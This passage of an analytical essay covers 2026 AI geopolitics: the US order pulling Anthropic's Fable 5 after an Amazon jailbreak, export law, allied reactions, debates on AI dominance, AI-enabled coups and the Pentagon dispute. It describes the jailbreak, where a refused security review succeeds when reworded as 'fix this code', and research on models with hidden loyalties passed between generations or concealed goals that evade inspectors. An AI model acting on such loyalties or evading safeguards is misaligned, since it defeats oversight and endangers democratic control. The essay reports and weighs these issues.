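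The US government gave such an order seventeen months later. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

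Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also rents computing power to it, soon found a "jailbreak", or a way around Fable 5's filters. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of every company's best models were a concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials about Fable 5.

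The government and Anthropic describe the next day differently. An administration official told Axios the government spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before it could provide either model to any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes Lutnick's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

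The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone, though Anthropic's other models kept working.

According to Fortune, the White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In his letter, Lutnick described the danger as the diversion of the models to military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and says it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

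Most of the published evidence supports Anthropic on the technical question. The company later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. These are the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code".

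The government defended the decision without publishing a comparable analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that it was "based on our evaluation of the risks", and not on a phone call. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and said that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Some observers suspected a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a national security blacklist.

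On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. OpenAI had received no such letter, but the same day it released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports.

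Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. In return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The promise to report malicious activity lets the government see more of what users do, so the dispute strengthened the panopticon effect as well as demonstrating the chokepoint.

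### Whether the order was legal

The US Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for certain sales. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concern particular customers, such as a Chinese chip factory that may be helping a weapons programme. No letter before the Anthropic directive had covered every foreigner in the world.

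The harder question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might claim to control. The weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a question. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if the filters didn't work. The broadest claim is that any use of the running model is an export, which Rozenshtein finds far from clear.

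Commerce had previously advised, however, that remote use of software is not an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS took this position in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies have relied on them ever since. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power. Lutnick's letter cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

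The November 2026 rule does not settle whether using a model is an export. BIS did not have to claim that it is, because the rule limits remote computing by controlling physical chips and the data centres that hold them. To withhold a running model again, the government would need another disputed letter or a new law. The threat of withholding may be enough for most purposes. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

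### How allies reacted

Allied politicians saw at once that the order could apply to them. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been testing the model when a foreign government switched it off. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* collects these reactions and an open letter in which nearly 80 security experts told the US government that it had taken the best tools away from defenders.

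The wish for independence predated the order. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud computing and AI, and Canada had published a national AI strategy that promised to strengthen its sovereignty. The shutdown gave supporters of such plans a vivid example, and in October *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) was still describing its effect on European opinion.

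European military allies of the United States complained about limited access to Mythos, which they wanted to help defend their networks. At first, the United States let only a few countries, including Britain, evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected NATO leaders to discuss access mostly in private when they met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, and barely mention it in the official business. By then, the United States had begun to widen allied access, and allies were asking for the model while also planning to do without it.

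The order showed that the United States can withdraw a frontier model from its allies within hours. It is weaker evidence that withdrawal works as coercion. Lutnick asked nothing of France or Britain, and the only concessions came from Anthropic. The shutdown also affected American users as much as foreign ones, so it would be a clumsy way to pressure one country. The arrangement of 26 June would suit that purpose much better, because the commerce secretary could change its list of approved organisations at will.

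### Satellite navigation and encryption

The United States has withheld technology from the world before. Until May 2000, the US military deliberately made the civilian signal from its Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites less accurate, so that a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres while military ones did much better. Europe and China both decided to build their own systems, partly because neither wanted to rely on a signal that the Pentagon controlled. Their other motives included jobs in the space industry and weapons that an opponent could not disable.

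President Clinton ended the deliberate errors just as Europe was planning its own system, Galileo. The Europeans went ahead over American objections, because a later president could have brought the errors back. Galileo offered its first services in 2016, 17 years after the European Commission proposed it. China approved BeiDou in 1994 and completed its worldwide coverage in 2020. Many phones now use several systems at once, and the United States can no longer deprive the world of satellite navigation by switching off its own system.

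Encryption took a different course. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies typically had to weaken the versions they sold abroad by limiting the secret key to 40 bits, which allows only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found such a key in eight days by trying values on about 120 ordinary computers and a few larger ones. Supporters of a strong encryption program called PGP printed its code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the program. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the export controls in January 2000.

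The controls did keep the encryption in much ordinary software weak for years, for Americans as well as foreigners. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could exploit this.

Encryption was easy to copy because anyone with the published mathematics and a home computer could write a version. Published model weights are just as easy to copy. A closed model running in an American data centre is more like GPS, a service that its operator can degrade or switch off at any moment. Chips are harder to replace than either kind of software because making them takes factories and machines that only a few companies know how to build.

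### Whether coercion drives customers away

Both precedents support an objection to this view. A supplier that cuts people off gives customers a reason to buy elsewhere, so each use of the power weakens it. Bracy cites a report that dozens of European governments, companies and organisations were leaving American technology companies or planning to, for fear of a "kill switch". Fear of losing customers also seems to restrain the American government. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The government withdrew the order in less than three weeks.

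The usual reply is that leaving takes too long and costs too much. A European bank that wanted to stop depending on Anthropic could easily move to OpenAI, but the same commerce secretary could send OpenAI a letter too. The bank could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, but it would still depend on advanced chips, most of them American designs, and would have to accept a weaker model for the hardest work. In July, the British and American institutes tested models by having them attack 41 known flaws in a browser component. The best closed models, with safeguards off, achieved full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The bank could also wait for a European frontier model, but Galileo needed 17 years to match GPS, which changed fairly little in that time, and the best AI models change every few months.

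Delay does not help a supplier whose customers can retaliate. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Within weeks it suspended them for a year as part of a truce in which the United States suspended a major expansion of its export blacklist. Few countries that depend on American AI could retaliate as effectively.

Estimates of how much harm a cut-off would do are still largely guesswork. Woodward and Rogoyski think the exposure of dependent states is more a future problem than a present one, because most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which a defender can fix without a frontier model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, and customers could return to the models they had used the week before. No government has yet withdrawn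 a model that another country's hospitals or grid operators had relied on for years.

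## The view that advantages spread and limits hold

The case for lasting dominance depends on several steps, and it fails if any one of them is wrong. Some sceptics think copying will wear down any lead. Others think institutions and physical processes will stop the leader from quickly turning better AI into power. A third argument is that a rival who stays only slightly behind can prevent the leader from ever becoming strong enough to dominate. All three arguments could hold even if AI keeps improving.

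### Why earlier leads faded

Countries that led the world in a technology have usually lost their lead, often despite trying hard to keep it. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting their machines. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America anyway, and by the end of 1790 a mill in Rhode Island was spinning cotton on machines he had rebuilt from memory. American companies dominated semiconductors until Japanese companies overtook them in memory chips in the 1980s. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay about a RAND model of competition in AI, attributes both losses to imitation, the spread of technology and diminishing returns.

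This history counts against the idea that a lead in AI will keep growing. Like Slater, AI researchers know methods they can take elsewhere, and they change employers more freely than he could. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that skilled people still move between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models are open-weight. Trade also spreads the technology, as in Davidson's example of the German robot factories.

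The political scientist Jeffrey Ding adds that inventing a technology first may matter less than using it widely. He argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because its large supply of ordinary trained engineers helped spread new manufacturing methods through many industries, although other countries did more of the pioneering science. If AI follows this pattern, the country whose factories, offices and public services use it best will gain most, even if another country has the best model. One country could still pull ahead, but the United States would be a less obvious winner, since it ranked only 21st in Microsoft's estimates of AI use.

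Some copying has clearly happened. According to the State of AI Report (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked first in July on the web development leaderboard run by Arena, a site that ranks AI models. It led only in web development and was not the best model overall.

The most developed reply is that wealth may not spread even if knowledge does. The RAND model has a leader and a follower, each with its own AI capabilities, economic use of AI, and computing infrastructure. Better AI can speed up AI research, which widens the gap directly. The leader can also spend its income from AI on more chips to improve its models and run more of them, which brings in more income. This second process can continue even if the follower's models are nearly as good, because the follower cannot afford to build as much computing infrastructure.

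The researcher ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 per cent of the runs, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income with the gap still widening. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities. Feedback from AI into AI research contributed to 96 per cent of those outcomes. Only 82 runs reached the same result through the accumulation of wealth and hardware alone, typically after about 14.5 years. Even when the leader already had five times the follower's income, the follower could prevent this slower kind of dominance in over 90 per cent of cases by holding back the leader's research and supply of computing power. The same policy worked in only 12 per cent of the cases driven by AI research.

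The model leaves out alliances and third countries, and it measures income rather than military power. Its results suggest that past leads are a fairly good guide to the future unless AI does much of the work of improving AI.

### How slowly capability becomes power

Early factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained very little, because the same shafts and belts still carried the power to the machines. The large gains came when owners realised they could put electric power wherever they needed it, and rebuilt their factories around the production line. They also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers. This took nearly 40 years from the opening of Thomas Edison's first central power station.

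Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They dispute the assumption that whoever leads in AI could quickly turn that lead into wealth or other kinds of power. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world, but over decades.

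"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower changes in how people and organisations work. Faster progress in methods does not remove delays in the later stages. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but it took more than two decades because an error on a real road can kill someone.

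Testing can also mislead. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A grid operator deciding whether to let AI open and close circuit breakers has similar reasons to be careful.

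Narayanan extended the argument in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* His team had tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose dramatically, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent that scores 70 per cent might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of its tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30 per cent of the time, which would make it useless for most unsupervised work.

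He also rejected the idea of a race to AGI in which the first country to reach some milestone collects the economic rewards. In his view, the models are already good enough to transform the economy, and the remaining work of reorganising around them is slow.

The economic evidence up to the spring of 2026 mostly supports him. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, weighs the idea that AI is a normal technology. Thompson is much more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, but he agrees with them about jobs so far. Economic growth had been about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

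Narayanan's judgement of AI's creativity has held up less well. In the July talk he said language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great science that connect apparently unrelated fields. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians used several computer programs to confirm every step.

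*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a week earlier forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. The proof fits Narayanan's earlier claim that AI does best where someone can check the answer, because a computer can check a proof. But AI can now help produce original work at the highest level in at least one field, which makes it riskier to assume that human creativity will hold back AI research.

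The proof is a poor test of the claim about slow economic change, because turning Claude's output into a theorem did not require rebuilding a factory or persuading a regulator. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. They admitted they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Ten days before Alpöge's announcement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change would limit the pace more than progress in capabilities would.

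One reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, AI might redesign a factory and train its workers. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not learn any human task, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing a job, then train a model on the recordings.

Some delays would remain however much work AI could do. Narayanan gives the example of testing medical treatments, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. But governments can shorten these delays when they are frightened enough. In 2020, several governments authorised COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. A government that believed it was losing a race for world power might accept similar shortcuts in its factories and armed forces.

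Slow adoption also holds back the follower. A country might copy a model in months and then need many years to reorganise its industries around it. If the leader has already reorganised its own industries, it could stay ahead in using AI even after the follower catches up in developing it.

In conflict, slow adoption gives much less protection. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their original essay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their answer to Thompson, they concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A small team with a good model can start breaking into an electricity company at once. The company may need weeks to test a software fix and schedule a shutdown of the affected equipment, and this delay helps the attacker. As in Leicht's example of the bank,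 the defender's security depends on how its AI compares with the attacker's.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this with a separate argument about resilience. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them to great effect, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI only if governments and companies pay for it, and they say that power grids, hospitals and schools are at real risk. Their work therefore gives good reasons to doubt that a leader could soon run another country's grid, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could disrupt one.

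### A rival one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the leader's AI becomes decisive at any point. The leader's advantage may depend on how far behind its rival is. If AI advances through numbered levels, AI at level 30 might let its owner overpower a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, even a rival one level behind.

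The leader would then need a large lead, which may be hard to get. Each further improvement may take more computing power and data than the last, while a follower can save effort by training its models on the leader's outputs. A foreign intelligence service could also steal the leader's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 would stop a high-priority operation by a powerful state. A rival that expected to lose might resort to sabotage or a military attack. If military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, a country would need to manufacture them before it could use better AI to win a war.

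Theft would close only part of the gap, because the thief needs chips to run the model. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If China stole the best American model, both countries would have equally good AI, but the United States could run about seven copies for every one China ran. That could matter a great deal in research or hacking, where many copies can work on a problem at once.

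Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score each outcome to show how such doubts change the incentive to race. They intend only the order of the scores to be meaningful.

| Outcome for one country | Score if racing can bring dominance | Score after their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

With the first set of scores, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The second set lowers the score for racing alone, because dominance is less certain, and the score when both race, because haste makes catastrophes more likely. A country whose rival holds back now gains nothing by racing. But if its rival races, it still scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so under these scores racing never leaves it worse off. The scores alone therefore don't justify holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum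 also argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and they suspect that the catastrophes could be worse than losing.

The idea that a close follower is safe is also weaker for tasks where a small difference in skill decides the result. Kimi K3 reached the top of the web development leaderboard in the same month that it failed to gain full control in any of the British and American browser tests. A rival can match the leader at building websites and still be far behind at breaking into software. Taking control of a browser is far less than world domination, but the tests show that a model a few months behind the leader can sometimes fail a task completely.

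Aschenbrenner argues that very rapid improvement in AI could also turn a short delay into a wide gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would hold a decisive advantage. That risk gives the leader a reason to fear winning, but it does little to reassure the rival, which would suffer the same disaster.

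*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* goes further, arguing that no state can be confident of winning. New weapons often perform unexpectedly in war, and a government may not know what its enemies have already learned or broken into. Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon, for instance, were inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered them in 2023. The essay accepts that one side's lead could eventually grow large enough to make the outcome clear, but it describes that moment as especially dangerous because the side expecting to lose might use nuclear weapons while it still could.

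## The view that the danger lies inside the leading country

The American lead in AI belongs to a few companies, and only their executives and a small number of officials can decide how the technology is used. Some researchers think these people are the main danger, because they could use the best AI to take over their own country. This view differs from the arguments so far, which mostly treat the United States and China as single actors, each with one plan.

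Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this case in detail. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The AI they have in mind surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can also control robots. It was far beyond what existed when they wrote.

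### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator can't do much alone. Soldiers have to fire the weapons, officials have to run the ministries, and workers have to keep the economy going, so any of these groups can block his plans by refusing. In August 1991 hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. But this protection has never been reliable. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government found other commanders who would.

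A ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines would need to persuade far fewer people. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. After a coup, the new ruler could even replace the people who had helped carry it out.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. One is that AI might openly obey a single leader, which could happen without any plot. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so some robots might carry out illegal orders.

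AI might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public while secretly working for one person. Developers already use AI to help build its successors, so a hidden loyalty could spread. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty to the next, until a loyal model reached the armed forces. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Military inspectors would test for this, but they might miss it if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs.

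The remaining danger is that a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves. A leader with sole access could set millions of copies to work on political strategy, new weapons or breaking into the army's robots. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. Sole access would also make it easier to hide loyalties in other AI systems.

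This view adds to the fear that one country will dominate the world. If a country did become that powerful, whoever had seized control of it would hold that power over everyone else. Efforts to win the international race could also make a coup easier. A government might merge its AI companies into one national project to stay ahead of a rival country, but anyone who captured that project would face no domestic competitor. Forethought therefore advises against such a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

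### Proposed safeguards

Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to prevent any one person from controlling the best AI alone. Developers would train their models to refuse to help with a coup and write the same rule into their contracts with governments. Independent auditors would examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Developers would also need security good enough to stop their own executives from using a version without safeguards.

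Developers would also share their most powerful systems with several independent groups. A legislature with the same AI as the president's staff, for example, would have a better chance of noticing a plan to evade the constitution. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model could not affect the whole force. They would make sure no single person directed enough military AI to stage a coup.

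Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They hope leaders will accept the safeguards now, while nobody knows who would benefit from a coup. They also think some, such as contract terms that the technology itself enforces, would be hard for one person to remove.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier could put limits on military AI. The dispute is the best evidence so far of what happens when an AI company refuses a government's demand, though nobody alleged a coup. The fullest record is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

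American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits. By January 2026 its terms for military users allowed offensive hacking, among other things, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

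On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", using a power Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

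Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had stopped using Claude.

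Hegseth's announcement went well beyond what the law allows. Just Security explained that the power covers purchases for a small set of highly sensitive systems and is not a way to impose sanctions. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's own lawyers gave a narrower account in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

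The Pentagon gave its official reason in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But once Claude was running on military systems, the company could not change it, shut it down or see what anyone asked it. The two limits were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting supported a better argument. He said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception, which would have given its executives a say in urgent military decisions.

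### Two courts disagree

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond first. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model.

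Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that designation. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work.

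Differences between the two laws explain part of the disagreement. The law Lin applied refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. The other includes the risk that someone might "manipulate" a system, and the majority decided that this required no bad motive. The majority wrote that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, also quotes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

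Her warning points to a problem with the safeguards against coups. If a company built the limits in its contracts into its software, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, the Pentagon would have stronger grounds for calling that company a supply chain risk than it had with Anthropic.

The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael announced after Lin's ruling that the label still applied. The designation under the second law did remain in force, and the appeals court's decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights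 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Who sees new models first

The government has also gained influence over who can use a model before its public release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A model that scores highly enough counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware.

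News reports often described the executive order as giving the government access to a model 30 days before public release. The order's text, reproduced in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), instead places this period before release to "other trusted partners", so the government can see a model before even the developer's favoured customers do. The order also invites developers to work with the government to "select trusted partners that will have early access".

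Developers can formally decline government review of their models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the executive order's provision that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement. But companies had reason to cooperate after the export order of 12 June took Anthropic's newest models offline.

Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers at the administration's request, before officials had finished designing the voluntary system. The company said such a process should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

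In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the White House was deciding which companies and organisations could use the latest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House calls participation voluntary, and one of its officials told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases.

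OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government approved customers for one model in June, and the commerce secretary's list for Mythos 5 is evidence of another case. The claim that such approval has become normal practice rests mainly on two anonymous sources cited by CNBC. Companies that want early access don't seem to know the rules, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

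### Who should have the last word

Hegseth's complaint about a corporate veto raises a serious concern. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials they appoint make military decisions, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. If an army depends on one company's model, that company's terms of use could restrict the army much as a law would, though no legislature voted for them. A company that also owns other infrastructure armies need, such as SpaceX with its satellites, would have even more influence. Amodei himself said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

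Giving the government control creates a different problem, because officials can use access to reward friends and punish critics. A bank with early access to a new model can strengthen its defences while a competitor without it has to wait. Companies hoping for early access would have a reason to avoid criticising officials, even if no one threatened them. The reports do not show that officials have chosen partners for political reasons, but unclear rules would make such favouritism hard to detect.

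Early government access could still help prevent a coup, by stopping a company's executives from being the only people with a powerful new model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent groups to have that access and the legislature to have its own experts. The executive order leaves the choice of partners to developers and the executive branch.

### Whether courts, elections and rival firms are enough

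The obvious objection is that companies and governments still face strong opposition. Lin overturned one of the two designations and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, and 149 former judges filed one too. The Constitution bars Trump from winning another presidential election, and Congress can rewrite the law that the appeals court interpreted broadly. Anthropic never had a monopoly it could use to dictate terms, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

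These protections have limits. Courts are slow, and Lin's final judgment came almost six months after the government acted. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

Competition among suppliers prevents any one company from having a veto, but it can also weaken resistance to the government by making a company that refuses an order easier to replace. In January Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. If every supplier accepts that term, buying from several will still protect against a hidden loyalty in one company's model, but no supplier will have a contractual right to refuse a lawful but dangerous use. The term does not permit an outright coup, which would be illegal, but it offers less protection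 against a leader who changes the law first or personally decides what counts as lawful.

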